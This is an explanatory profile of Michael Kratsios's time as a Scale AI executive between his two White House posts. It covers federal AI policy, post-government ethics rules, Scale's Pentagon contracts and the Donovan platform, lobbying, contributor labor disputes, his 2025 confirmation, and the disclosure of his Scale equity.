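# Michael Kratsios at Scale AI, 2021 to 2025

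## Who is Michael Kratsios, and how did he come to Scale AI?

Michael Kratsios is an American technology executive and government official. Since March 2025 he has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal science and technology policy. He also worked at OSTP during Donald Trump's first term, where he rose to US Chief Technology Officer. For six months of that term he was also the Pentagon's acting head of research. Between his two periods in government, he was managing director of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for training AI models, for almost four years.

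### What Scale AI sold in 2021

Scale's original business was data labelling, in which people tag, write, rank or correct examples that a model then learns from. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI raises $325M as former top Amazon exec joins* (2021) describes the process for road data. Customers sent in raw recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Workers marked the cars and other objects in each scan, and neural networks did part of the tagging. Quality-control software then looked for mistakes, and people checked again for subtle ones. Many of the best learning algorithms were free to download, so assembling the data was often the hardest part of building a model. By 2021 Scale also sold software, notably Nucleus, which let developers search their own data for wrong labels and for situations where a model needed more examples.

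*Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the company's April 2021 valuation was more than double that of the previous December, annual revenue was on course for $100 million, and the staff had grown from about 100 to 300 in a year. Scale had started mainly with self-driving cars, and its customers included Toyota and General Motors, but by then they also included PayPal and Pinterest. SiliconANGLE adds OpenAI and Nvidia. A company blog post, *Scale AI's Series E* (Wang, 2021), lists the Department of Defense and the Air Force first among its customers.

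Kratsios was a senior executive at Scale, but Alexandr Wang, who wrote that post, co-founded the company and was its chief executive throughout Kratsios's time there. Wang was still "founder and chief executive officer" when he testified to a House committee in April 2025, after Kratsios had left (Wang, 2025). *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang* (Nusca, 2025) reported his move to Meta that June. Some accounts wrongly put Kratsios in charge of Scale. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* has him leaving government "to run" the company, and the Revolving Door Project's watchdog profile, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), places its 2021 lobbying "under Kratsios's leadership".

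### From Thiel's firms to the Pentagon

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and began his career as an analyst at the bank Barclays. From 2010 he worked for Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the job history he gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, he rose from associate to chief compliance officer to chief financial officer at Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, and then served as principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital until 2017. His background was in finance and compliance, with some exposure to technology companies through Thiel's investments.

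He entered the White House in 2017 as deputy US Chief Technology Officer. The deputy's job turned out to be larger than its title, because Trump left the senior science posts empty for a long time. Physics World describes Kratsios as effectively the president's science adviser until the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took that position in January 2019. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as US Chief Technology Officer, unanimously, on August 1, 2019, a date given in the White House biography that EES2 Alliance's *Michael Kratsios* reproduces. (His own résumé runs the two jobs together and has him as Chief Technology Officer from 2017.)

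In July 2020 Trump gave him a second job, as acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon official in charge of research, prototyping and technology development. He held both posts until January 2021. Kratsios says he managed a research budget of over $60 billion and an organization of ten thousand people. The organization included DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Defense Innovation Unit, whose task is to bring commercial technology into the military.

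### The AI policies of the first term

When Kratsios joined Scale, he was known mostly for his work on AI policy, above all the American AI Initiative, which Trump launched by executive order on February 11, 2019. The order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), directed federal agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more government data and computing power to AI researchers, and favor AI in their fellowship and training programs. It also called for a plan to protect American AI technology from rival states and gave the budget office 180 days to write guidance on regulation.

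The order provided no money. Agencies that fund research were to budget whatever amount was "appropriate for this prioritization", and American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) noted a day later that the level of research spending was still unsettled. Kratsios's 2025 résumé calls him the strategy's architect, while in October 2023 he told a House committee that he "helped architect" it. The second description seems more accurate, because the order involved much of the executive branch.

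In 2020, the administration proposed to double federal spending on research into AI and quantum computing. Scale's 2021 announcement of his hiring credited Kratsios with "committing to" a doubling, but by 2025 he was telling the Senate Commerce Committee that he had helped in "securing a historic doubling". The headlines he listed for the same committee describe a plan. In one from February 2020, Trump "wants to" double spending, and in one from that August, the White House "aims to" raise it by 30% in 2021. Presidents propose research budgets and Congress sets them, so those headlines support calling it a "planned doubling".

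The national AI research institutes were more tangible. These are university-based groups that receive federal funds to work on a theme, such as AI tutors for the classroom or the machine learning behind self-driving cars. Kratsios usually cites the $1 billion program he announced in August 2020, but that figure also covers quantum research. The Revolving Door Project gives a figure of $140 million for the university AI institutes.

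He led the American side in negotiating AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and spoke at its ministerial meeting in Paris on May 21, 2019. The principles are non-binding guidelines for governments and developers on making AI safe, transparent and respectful of human rights. Stanford HAI's *Michael J.K. Kratsios*, a biography from his Scale years, calls them the first AI policy guidelines agreed between governments.

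The budget office's guidance on regulation, known as M-21-06, matters most here because it sets out an approach that Kratsios kept defending at Scale and afterwards. The 2019 order set a deadline of August 2019, but the final memo came out on November 17, 2020, fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump lost the election. The budget director signed the memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), and addressed it to the heads of all agencies. It covered only AI outside government and imposed nothing directly on companies.

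In the memo, Vought asked agencies to work through a sequence of questions before writing any rule: whether there is a specific problem that existing law does not cover, how the AI system's risk compares with that of whatever it would replace, and whether the rule's benefits would exceed its costs, including the cost to innovation. If the AI makes things safer overall, the rules "presumably should permit" it. An agency that still sees a need to act should match its response to the danger. For low-risk uses, it might require disclosure, educate consumers or do nothing. For high-risk uses, it should consider who could be hurt, whether back-up systems exist, and how anyone would detect and repair a failure. Vought also pushed agencies toward alternatives to regulation, such as voluntary standards and pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, and said they might in some circumstances use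 their powers against burdensome state laws.

Under this sector-specific, risk-based approach, each agency regulates AI in the field it already oversees and sets stricter rules where more harm is possible. The memo also lists ten principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, but its strongest language is about restraint. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossible standard.

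Outside reviews of the memo were mixed. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* found the memo reasoned and its scope sensible, but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The law firm Wiley's client note, *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, called it a relatively light touch and noted the awkward timing, since agencies had to submit plans for following the memo by May 17, 2021, under a different president.

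Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched public records in late 2022 and found that around 88% of the agencies probably required to file a plan had not done so. They also checked 45 legal requirements from three federal AI measures, including the 2019 order, and could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40%. They may have missed steps that agencies took but did not publish. They attributed the failures to limited expertise, weak leadership and vague mandates across two administrations. Kratsios had left office four months before the plans were due, but the guidance described on his résumé as "the world's first AI regulatory guidance" had little visible effect on the agencies it addressed.

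### The move in March 2021

Kratsios left government with the rest of the administration in January 2021 and started at Scale in March, according to his answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. The hire became public on May 27, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Scale had made him head of strategy. The company's announcement, which AIwire published on June 1 as *Former US CTO Michael Kratsios Joins Scale AI* (2021), gave his full title as managing director and head of strategy. Some articles date his move to May or June because that is when the news came out.

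The announcement gives the purpose of the job as "accelerating the development of AI across industries", which is nearly Scale's mission statement. The rest is a list of his White House policies, and it quotes neither Kratsios nor Wang. His own explanation came later, in his nomination papers, where he told senators that his time at the company equipped him to "bridge the gap between government and industry". He was arguing for his 2025 appointment, so this is only indirect evidence of what he had in mind in 2021.

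Scale's reasons for hiring Kratsios are easier to guess. It was expanding beyond labelling and into more industries, including government, and he had recently overseen the Pentagon's research. In April, the month after he started, Scale announced that it had raised another $325 million to keep growing. Kratsios also had a personal connection to Scale through Thiel, whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, had already invested in the company. Scale's announcement of the hiring doesn't mention Thiel, and it is unknown whether he played any part in it.

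### The rules on leaving government

Federal law generally allows a senior official to join a defense contractor. It mainly restricts whom the official may then approach, and for how long. Under the central rule, section 207(c) of the federal criminal code, for one year after leaving a senior post a former official may not contact the old department on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence an official decision. The Bureau of Reclamation's ethics notice for departing staff, *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*, explains that this covers levels II to V of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's top posts. The under secretary's post is at level II. An ethics lawyer would have to say how each rule treats an acting official, but on a plain reading Kratsios could not approach the Pentagon for Scale until January 2022, some ten months into the job. Another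 part of section 207 permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a particular contract that they worked on personally and substantially.

A second, longer restriction comes from section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act, which, as DeLacy (2018) summarizes it, forbids former Pentagon civilians at level III or higher from engaging in lobbying activities for two years. Covington's *Revisions to the Department of Defense Revolving Door Rules* (2018) stresses that the ban covers the whole department and applies to behind-the-scenes help as well as direct contact. Until January 2023, Kratsios therefore could not lobby the Pentagon or help colleagues do so, but the ban did not cover Congress, so he could make Scale's case to lawmakers from his first day.

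ACC (2021), a guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel, lists two further rules for certain former Pentagon staff. One bars some acquisition and contracting officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year. The other requires written ethics advice before a move to a defense contractor within two years of leaving. Both depend on the official's earlier role in procurement, and the Senate's 2025 questionnaire for Kratsios included no question about either. Trump's ethics pledge had gone further, with a five-year ban on lobbying one's former agency, but he revoked it as he left office.

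Enforcement was patchy. In a September 2021 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that contractors bidding for Pentagon work had to declare that their employees complied with several of the older rules, but not with the newer lobbying ban. GAO recommended that the Pentagon consider closing the gap, and the Pentagon agreed. Moves like Kratsios's were also common. According to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021), the big contractors GAO examined employed 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019.

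There is no documented question about Kratsios's own compliance in his Senate disclosures or in the work of the Revolving Door Project, which would have had every reason to raise one. The closest the group's profile comes is a report that Scale spent $340,000 on lobbying in 2021. The Department of Defense was among the targets, and Kratsios could not lobby it that year, but the profile does not allege that he took part. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had never faced an ethics complaint. Asked on the same form about any activity over ten years aimed at influencing legislation or public policy, he answered "None". That seems at odds with his résumé, which says he oversaw Scale's "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers", though he may have taken the question to mean lobbying for clients. A forbidden phone call or meeting would leave little public trace, so the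 absence of a complaint is only modest evidence that he kept to the rules.

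## What did he do at Scale, and how did its government business grow?

Kratsios gave the fullest description of his job at Scale in papers he submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. In his résumé, he wrote that he led business strategy and global affairs and oversaw the enterprise and public sector businesses, international expansion, and dealings with governments and policymakers. Elsewhere in the papers, he said that he managed large budgets and belonged to a team that helped grow the company to a valuation of nearly $14 billion. That was almost double its valuation in the spring he arrived.

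There is little outside evidence for most of this. Scale's 2021 hiring announcement gave his title and a general aim, and when the company later publicized its government work, it usually quoted Wang. From around 2023 the public sector unit had its own general manager, John Brennan, a veteran of the Army and the intelligence agencies (not the former CIA director). Kratsios presumably supervised the unit from a level above Brennan, but no one has published an account of a particular deal he made or a product he shaped.

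His work as a public representative is much better documented. He gave the Senate a list of 14 speeches and panels from May 2021 to October 2024, with none in 2022 and half in 2024. In his October 2023 House testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, he named the Pentagon's AI office and the Army among Scale's customers. He says he oversaw Scale's international expansion, which included a European headquarters in London. Scale announced the headquarters in May 2024 and hoped to employ more than fifty engineers and developers there. But City AM's *Youngest self-made billionaire chooses London for European HQ* again quotes Wang rather than Kratsios.

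### The Army contract of 2020

Scale's government business started before Kratsios joined. In late September 2020, the Army awarded the company a research contract to find better ways to produce labelled datasets for military AI. Edwards (2020) reported that the contract had a potential value of $90.8 million and that the Army had received one bid. According to HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, an entry in a commercial database of procurement records, the contract began on September 29, 2020 and ended in September 2024.

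Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation from early 2024, that Scale's first Pentagon contract was for Project Maven, the military AI program that Google employees had protested in 2018 because it analyzed drone footage. This is almost certainly the Army contract, since the deal they describe was signed in 2020 and worth around $100 million over four years. Their sources said the Pentagon had asked Scale to apply, and one said officials "held their hand through the process". The Pentagon declined to comment on the negotiations.

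The award came two or three months after Kratsios became the Pentagon's acting research chief in July 2020, and about six months before he started at Scale. The timing is a little awkward, because he supervised the department's laboratories and the Army Research Laboratory was the customer. But there is no evidence that he chose Scale or knew about the contract, and its $90 million value was tiny compared with a research budget of more than $60 billion. If he had been closely involved, section 207 would have permanently barred him from representing Scale on the contract.

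### Ceilings and money

Scale's growth can be measured by contract ceilings or by obligations, and press releases often blur the difference. A ceiling is the most that agencies may spend under a contract. An obligation is money that an agency has legally committed, often one order at a time, and the contractor is paid as it does the work. Under the 2020 Army contract, the Army obligated $16.5 million at the start and a total of $105.6 million by the end, close to the ceiling of $110.2 million.

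Scale's next big announcement came in early 2022. Defense Advancement's *Scale AI to Accelerate US Government AI Capabilities* (2022) reports that Scale became a "government-wide" AI partner under an agreement with a $249 million ceiling. The agreement was with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which wanted a quick way for agencies to buy tests of AI systems. JAIC's own notice listed 79 approved vendors and a limit of $15 million for each agreement. Being on the list let Scale compete for orders, but it doesn't seem to have won any. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* shows no money obligated to Scale as of April 2025.

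Jeans and Cai called the announcement misleading because it left out the other companies. It did use the word "ceiling", but few readers outside government contracting would know that a ceiling is only the most that could be spent under the agreement. The figure was still in use in 2025, when Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, credited Scale with federal contracts worth over $350 million. The two it listed were this agreement and a new Army contract with a ceiling of $99 million.

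The Forbes total is a better guide to how much business Scale had. Using procurement records, Jeans and Cai counted $90 million in public contracts from 2020 to the third quarter of 2023, excluding any secret work. Nearly $80 million had come from the Maven contract by the time they wrote. Brennan told them that federal revenue had grown 160% since 2021 and that Scale had 20 active government contracts. The public sector staff had passed 100. Government work was still a small part of Scale's business. By late 2023, the company's revenue was running at $750 million a year, mainly because AI developers wanted people to rate and correct the output of their language models.

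### Donovan and the testing of language models

Scale's main new product for government in these years was Donovan, a platform that lets military staff use large language models to search and summarize their own documents. According to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a classified government network*, Scale launched Donovan on May 10, 2023, with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as the first customer. Donovan ran on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Scale tuned it further using human feedback on its answers. In a statement to a Senate forum, Wang called Donovan the first large language model on a classified US government network.

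According to Jeans and Cai, military officers complained twice that Scale was overselling its work. The company had said that Donovan would serve the corps in "critical use cases" and could cut the time needed to prepare air tasking orders, which assign aircraft to missions, from three days to hours. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan then told Scale executives that they had overstated the partnership. Forbes's sources said that Scale had no access to the corps's air tasking orders then and that the Army hadn't approved Donovan for critical uses. Brennan stood by the press release.

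Two people told Forbes that some months later General Michael Kurilla of US Central Command watched a live demonstration and told Wang that Donovan was not ready for production. Brennan denied that Kurilla had said so. Wang said that more than 80 government organizations were using the software, but two sources described most of that use as trials and pilots, which Scale was struggling to turn into full contracts. These accounts come from anonymous former employees and industry sources, and Scale disputed parts of them. The complaint about air tasking orders is the most convincing because it involves a named officer and a specific claim in a press release.

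In February 2024, Scale won a one-year contract from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the JAIC's successor, to work out how the military should test language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) explains why such testing is hard. To test a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, evaluators hold back some labelled pictures and count the mistakes. But a language model may give five accurate answers to one question, with small differences in wording that change the meaning.

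Scale planned to have Defense Department insiders help write prompts and good answers, and to have reviewers check each pair until it matched what one would expect from someone in the military. Scale would then use these held-back examples to score existing models, and write a short "model card" for each on where it works well and where it is likely to fail. Eventually the models were supposed to alert officials when someone used them outside the areas Scale had tested. DefenseScoop gives no price for the contract. Kratsios had urged Congress four months earlier to base AI rules on this sort of testing, so the contract closely fit his public argument, although DefenseScoop quotes only Wang.

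### Agreements signed after he left

Scale made two more large military agreements after Kratsios left in January 2025. In August 2025, Scale AI (2025) announced the $99 million Army research contract that Legis1 counted. HigherGov reported that $2.3 million had been obligated three weeks after the contract began, with five years still to run. In September 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a separate agreement worth up to $100 million, and it raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026.

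The $500 million figure for Scale's Defense Department agreement is a raised ceiling, as Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) explains, though Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) calls it a $500 million contract. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), a company post, also describes the figure as potential value and attributes the increase to demand beyond the original limit. In July 2026, the Revolving Door Project counted seven Defense Department contracts for Scale during Trump's second term, worth $12.3 million in total. That count may miss some orders under the new agreement, but it suggests that actual awards can lag far behind the announced figure.

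| Start | Agreement | Ceiling | Obligated to Scale | Kratsios's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army research on labelled data | $110.2 million (first announced as $90.9 million) | $105.6 million in total | Acting Pentagon research chief |
| January 2022 | JAIC purchasing agreement for AI testing | $249 million, shared by 79 vendors | $0 by April 2025 | Scale executive |
| August 2025 | Army research and development | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by September 2025 | OSTP director |
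| September 2025 | Pentagon AI office agreement | $100 million, then $500 million from May 2026 | No figure published with the announcements | OSTP director |

Scale also won smaller awards while Kratsios was there. One of the last was Ascend, a Pentagon prototype project that Govly lists at about $1.3 million from November 2024.

### The TikTok deal

In the fall of 2022, Wang wanted Scale to supply TikTok with insights for its advertisers, and he hoped that a pilot worth less than $1 million would lead to something much bigger. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, was then under a US national security review. Three people with direct knowledge told Jeans and Cai, for the Forbes investigation, that members of Scale's leadership panicked, partly because they feared losing government work, and that Wang went ahead over their objections. Forbes then revealed that ByteDance had planned to track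 particular Americans through the app. Scale ended the talks less than a month after the partnership began, and Wang said that no data or money had changed hands.

Jeans and Cai don't name Kratsios in their report, so it is unknown whether he objected or was consulted. He had good reason to object. On November 1, 2022, he published an article in *Foreign Policy* criticizing state and local governments for buying banned Chinese technology, and a TikTok contract at his own company would have been embarrassing.

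### Lobbying, and the answer "None"

Scale's lobbying spending rose from $340,000 in 2021 to $1.17 million in 2022, then fell to $860,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project. Much of the lobbying concerned the AI provisions of the annual defense authorization bill. The company used its own lobbyists and outside firms, including Ballard Partners, which has close ties to Trump.

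Other published totals are hard to reconcile with these. Jeans and Cai give $1.95 million from 2020 to the third quarter of 2023, which is probably a few hundred thousand dollars lower than the watchdog's figures imply. Legis1 gives $5.2 million from 2020 to mid-2025, which is well over a million higher. The most likely reason for the higher total is that it counts some spending twice. A company with in-house lobbyists includes its payments to outside firms in its own disclosures, and those firms report the same money as income. Only $3.03 million of Legis1's total comes from Scale's in-house filings. The yearly figures are therefore reliable enough to show that spending jumped in 2022 and later fell partway back, but not to establish the exact amounts.

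This makes it seem strange that Kratsios answered "None" when the Senate questionnaire asked about direct or indirect efforts to influence policy. His testimony and writing, as well as his résumé, seem to conflict with that answer. In his House testimony, he asked Congress to fund a shared computing and data resource for AI researchers. In August 2023 he published an article titled "End the STA", which called for an end to a science agreement with China. It is hard to see that article as anything other than an attempt to influence policy.

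However, he listed the testimony and the article elsewhere on the same form, so he wasn't hiding them. The question also asks for "the names of clients represented" and appears among others about conflicts of interest, so he could reasonably have taken it to mean lobbying for hire. Read literally, it would cover his four years of making policy at the White House, and no former official could truthfully answer "None". He may also have felt that supervising lobbyists was different from lobbying, but that doesn't fit well with the question's use of "indirectly". He seems more likely to have read the question narrowly than to have tried to deceive. Still, his answer gave senators no description of what he had done with policymakers on Scale's behalf.

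### The dispute over contributors

Senators pressed him harder on the people who label Scale's data. After his February 2025 hearing, Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, sent him written questions, which appear in the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). She cited a *Washington Post* report that Scale delayed or canceled payments to workers in the Philippines and often paid them below the minimum wage. She also raised US lawsuits alleging that Scale treated workers as independent contractors to withhold pay and benefits. In one, workers said they had to view images of murders, fatal car accidents and assaults on children without proper safeguards, and suffered psychological harm. Former Scale workers had also complained directly to her office about wage theft and broken promises on pay.

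Cantwell asked Kratsios what he had done to make sure these workers were paid fairly, and what he had done to keep them safe. He answered both questions with the same sentence, saying he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with taskers, "which Scale calls contributors". When she asked how outsourcing to countries with weak labor protections fit with American leadership in AI, he repeated the point and added a general commitment to responsible supply chains.

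The division of labor he describes is plausible, since his résumé lists the enterprise and public sector businesses as his responsibility and does not mention the contributor workforce. But he also told the committee that he led business strategy for the whole company, and he took some credit for its growth. That growth depended heavily on contributors, because the surge in revenue after 2022 came from AI developers buying human feedback. The Army contract was also for labelled data. His answer could still be true of that contract if Scale's own employees did the labelling, and the Army listed San Francisco as the place of work. No senator followed up on this in the written questions.

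Kratsios disclosed on his questionnaire that he was personally a defendant in a proposed class action, filed on December 10, 2024 against "a former employer", by people making claims under California labor law about their status as independent contractors. He didn't name the employer. It is almost certainly Scale, given the subject and his job history, but this is inferred from his description rather than established by a court document. His being a defendant is weak evidence of what he did, because California law allows workers to bring some wage claims against owners, officers and managing agents personally, and the plaintiffs may have picked him for his seniority. No court had approved the suit as a class action when he filled in the form, and its outcome is unclear.

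### How much of this was his doing?

Scale won its most important government contract before Kratsios joined, so he can't take credit for winning it as a Scale executive. But the Army may have obligated as much as $89 million of the $105.6 million it obligated under the contract while he was there. Totals for his years therefore greatly overstate how much business he brought in. He may have helped keep the Army satisfied, and the contract's potential value rose by about $19 million over its life, but it is unknown whether he contributed to that increase.

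He has a stronger claim to credit for Donovan and the testing contract. Both came out of a business he says he oversaw, at a time when his knowledge of the Pentagon would have been useful, and his two-year lobbying ban had ended four months before Donovan launched. But this claim rests on his job description, not on anything he is known to have done. That job description also makes him partly responsible for how Scale advertised the business, including the $249 million agreement that brought in no money and the claims about Donovan that an Army colonel disputed.

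## How did he leave for the White House, and what became of his ties to Scale?

In November 2024, after Trump won the presidential election, Kratsios began working on technology policy for the transition team, which prepares a new president's plans and staff. He was still a managing director at Scale. The main federal conflict-of-interest law didn't stop him from holding both jobs, because it applies to government employees, and transition staff usually aren't government employees. For about two months, he helped prepare an administration that Scale hoped to sell to. Little public detail is available about what he worked on or whether he stayed away from matters that affected the company.

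On December 22, Trump announced on Truth Social that he had chosen Kratsios as both director of OSTP and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (Braswell, 2025, *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*). The second is a White House staff position that needs no Senate vote. Kratsios left Scale in January 2025, and he also gave up positions at Stanford, the investment firm Dunes Point Capital and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The formal nomination followed on January 22.

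### The case for and against him

One objection was that Kratsios would be the first OSTP director without a doctorate. His only degree is a bachelor's in politics, whereas earlier directors had trained as scientists or engineers. The objection has some force, because the director advises the president on all of science and Kratsios had worked mainly on AI, quantum computing and telecommunications. In the record of his February 25 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), he answers this kind of worry by saying he would build "a deep bench of policy experts".

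Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, noted in his written questions that OSTP reportedly had 35 staff in July 2017, down from 135 under the previous administration, and still only 58 in April 2019. Kratsios was at OSTP for nearly all of that period. Schatz asked him to commit to consistent staffing, but Kratsios said only that he would assess the office's needs.

His supporters cited his experience. Senator Bill Hagerty, who had worked with him on 5G while ambassador to Japan, told the committee that Kratsios had seen the potential of AI nearly a decade earlier. Hagerty also credited him with helping Scale become one of the most valuable private AI companies, and cited his research on government purchases of banned Chinese technology. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, praised his first-term work on AI, quantum computing and 5G.

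The hearing record also contains many letters supporting him. The president of Carnegie Mellon and two associations of research universities were among the writers, which suggests that his lack of a doctorate didn't much trouble the institutions with the most at stake. Technology executives and investors sent a joint letter whose signers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy US Chief Technology Officer.

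Some of the other support came from people with ties to Kratsios or Scale. The head of the Foundation for American Innovation, where Kratsios had been a board member until January, signed two letters. The president of the Council on Competitiveness, where he had been a fellow, signed one letter and wrote another. A partner at Founders Fund, the Thiel firm that had invested in Scale, also signed the technology letter. These letters are weaker evidence of his reputation than those from the universities.

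The day after the hearing, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said it was encouraged by his words and track record that scientists could work constructively with him. The committee approved him 24 to 4, and the full Senate confirmed him on March 25. The White House's *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025) gives the vote as 74 to 25. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 21 of his votes came from Democrats or the independents who caucus with them.

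### When did he leave Scale?

Kratsios gave three different years for his departure in his own filings. In the conflicts section of his Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire, he wrote twice that his employment ended on January 17, 2024, although the job list and résumé in the same filing show him at Scale until 2025. In his financial disclosure as a nominee, published by ProPublica, a note on his agreements with past employers gives the date as January 17, 2021, but the table of positions lists him at Scale from March 2021 to January 2025. Kratsios's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), his first annual report as director, repeats both the 2021 and 2025 dates.

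Kratsios almost certainly left Scale on January 17, 2025, the Friday before Trump's inauguration. In January 2021 he was still in government and had not yet started at Scale. If he had left in January 2024, Scale would have had no reason to pay him the $21,953 in salary or bonus listed in the 2026 report, which covers 2025. That amount is plausible for two or three weeks' work at his level. The wrong years look like typing errors, though the two ethics officials who certified the 2026 report missed one of them.

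### His pay and shares

The two disclosures show what he earned and held.

| Interest in Scale | Nominee disclosure, 2025 | Annual report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | $751,000 | $21,953 |
| Common shares | $1 million to $5 million | None listed |
| Capital gains on shares | $1 million to $5 million | None listed |
| Vested stock options | $1 million to $5 million | None listed |
| Retirement plan, in an index fund | $100,000 to $250,000 | $100,000 to $250,000 |

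Filers report exact salaries but give most assets and investment income in broad ranges, so his shares and options together could have been worth between $2 million and $10 million. The capital gains are money he had already made on Scale stock, so he had probably sold some before joining the government. The $751,000 is mostly his pay for 2024, because a nominee's form covers the previous calendar year and the current one up to the filing date.

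When Kratsios left Scale, he forfeited the stock options he had not yet earned and kept his vested ones, which gave him seven years to buy shares at a fixed price. He promised the Senate that if confirmed he would sell all his Scale equity, along with his bitcoin and ether. Keeping the options would have given him a direct stake in Scale's growth throughout Trump's second term. With ethics officials' approval, he kept his Scale retirement plan and health savings account, but the company no longer pays into either.

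### How the conflict rules work

A nominee first files a financial disclosure. Ethics lawyers at the agency and at the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, check it for holdings that could conflict with the job. The nominee then signs an ethics agreement, a letter to the agency stating which holdings they will sell and which decisions they will stay out of. In his questionnaire, Kratsios referred to such an agreement and said it covers both divestiture and recusal.

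Divestiture usually means a sale. Robert Rizzi, a tax lawyer who advises executives entering government, told Fortune (2024) that officials can also give assets away or donate them to a foundation. Because a forced sale can bring a large tax bill, an official may ask for a certificate of divestiture before selling. Under a standard certificate from the Office of Government Ethics (2025), an official who moves the proceeds into US government debt or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale can defer the capital gains tax, normally until they sell the new investments.

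Recusal covers the time before the sale and some of the time after it. The agreement signed by Ethan Klein, the next US Chief Technology Officer after Kratsios, shows the usual wording (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). Klein promised not to take part "personally and substantially" in particular matters that would affect his own finances, as section 208 of the criminal code requires. A particular matter concerns specific parties or a narrow group, such as a contract or a rule for a single industry. A broad national strategy for AI would usually not count, even if it helped a company whose shares the official still owned.

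Selling the shares ends that conflict. But for a year after officials leave an employer, a separate rule generally keeps them out of any matter in which that employer is a party, such as a contract or a lawsuit. For Kratsios, the year would have run until January 2026 and covered the agreements Scale signed with the Army and the Pentagon's AI office in 2025. OSTP doesn't award Pentagon contracts, and there is no sign that he was involved in either agreement.

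Officials normally have 90 days after confirmation to carry out their promises and certify that they have done so. The Office of Government Ethics warns them on the certification form that the public will be able to read it.

### Did he sell before Meta invested?

In mid-June, less than three months after the Senate confirmed Kratsios, Axios (2025) reported that Meta had finalized a deal to pay about $15 billion for 49% of Scale. That price valued Scale at about $30 billion, more than double its valuation of nearly $14 billion during his time there. Droege, who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, wrote to reassure people that some of the news coverage had been wrong.

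Kratsios may have missed most of that increase if he sold before the deal, but his stake could have doubled in value while he was in office if he sold afterwards. The usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on June 23, several days after Axios's report, so he could have met it either way. Selling after the deal would not in itself have been improper, but he would have been directing federal AI policy while he stood to gain from one of the year's largest AI deals.

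His published disclosures don't give the date of the sale. He still held the equity when he completed his questionnaire in early 2025, and the 2026 report lists none at the end of 2025. He could have sold it before or after the Meta deal, which fell in the middle of that period. Officials must generally report individual trades within 45 days, but the transactions ProPublica has collected, which run to March 2026, include no sale of Scale stock.

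The annual report lists no transactions, but his other filings show dozens of trades in investment funds during 2025. It also shows no capital gain from Scale, although the form's instructions call for listing any job-related asset that produced more than $200 in income during the year, even if the official no longer owns it. He may have left the gain out because a certificate of divestiture had deferred the tax on it, but this is a guess.

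An index kept by the Office of Government Ethics lists two certificates issued to him in 2025, without exact dates or descriptions of the assets. They could cover his Scale stock, his cryptocurrency or both. According to the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, the government must release such certificates to anyone who asks. They have an attachment for the assets, so they could show what he had permission to sell, but not when he sold it. A certification of compliance might narrow the date, but none for Kratsios has been found.

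The public knows somewhat more about David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Axios reported that White House memos disclosed that Sacks and his firm had sold around $200 million in crypto-related assets, and later that he planned to sell holdings in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### The revolving door

Critics see Kratsios's career as an example of the revolving door between government and the companies it buys from or regulates. The Revolving Door Project argues this mostly by listing his ties, from Thiel's firms to the Pentagon and Scale and back to the White House. It also describes the president's council of science advisers, which he leads with Sacks, as almost entirely industry executives and venture capitalists with money in AI. Kratsios also led Tech Force, a program to bring about a thousand technologists into agencies for two years, many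 of them from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Palantir.

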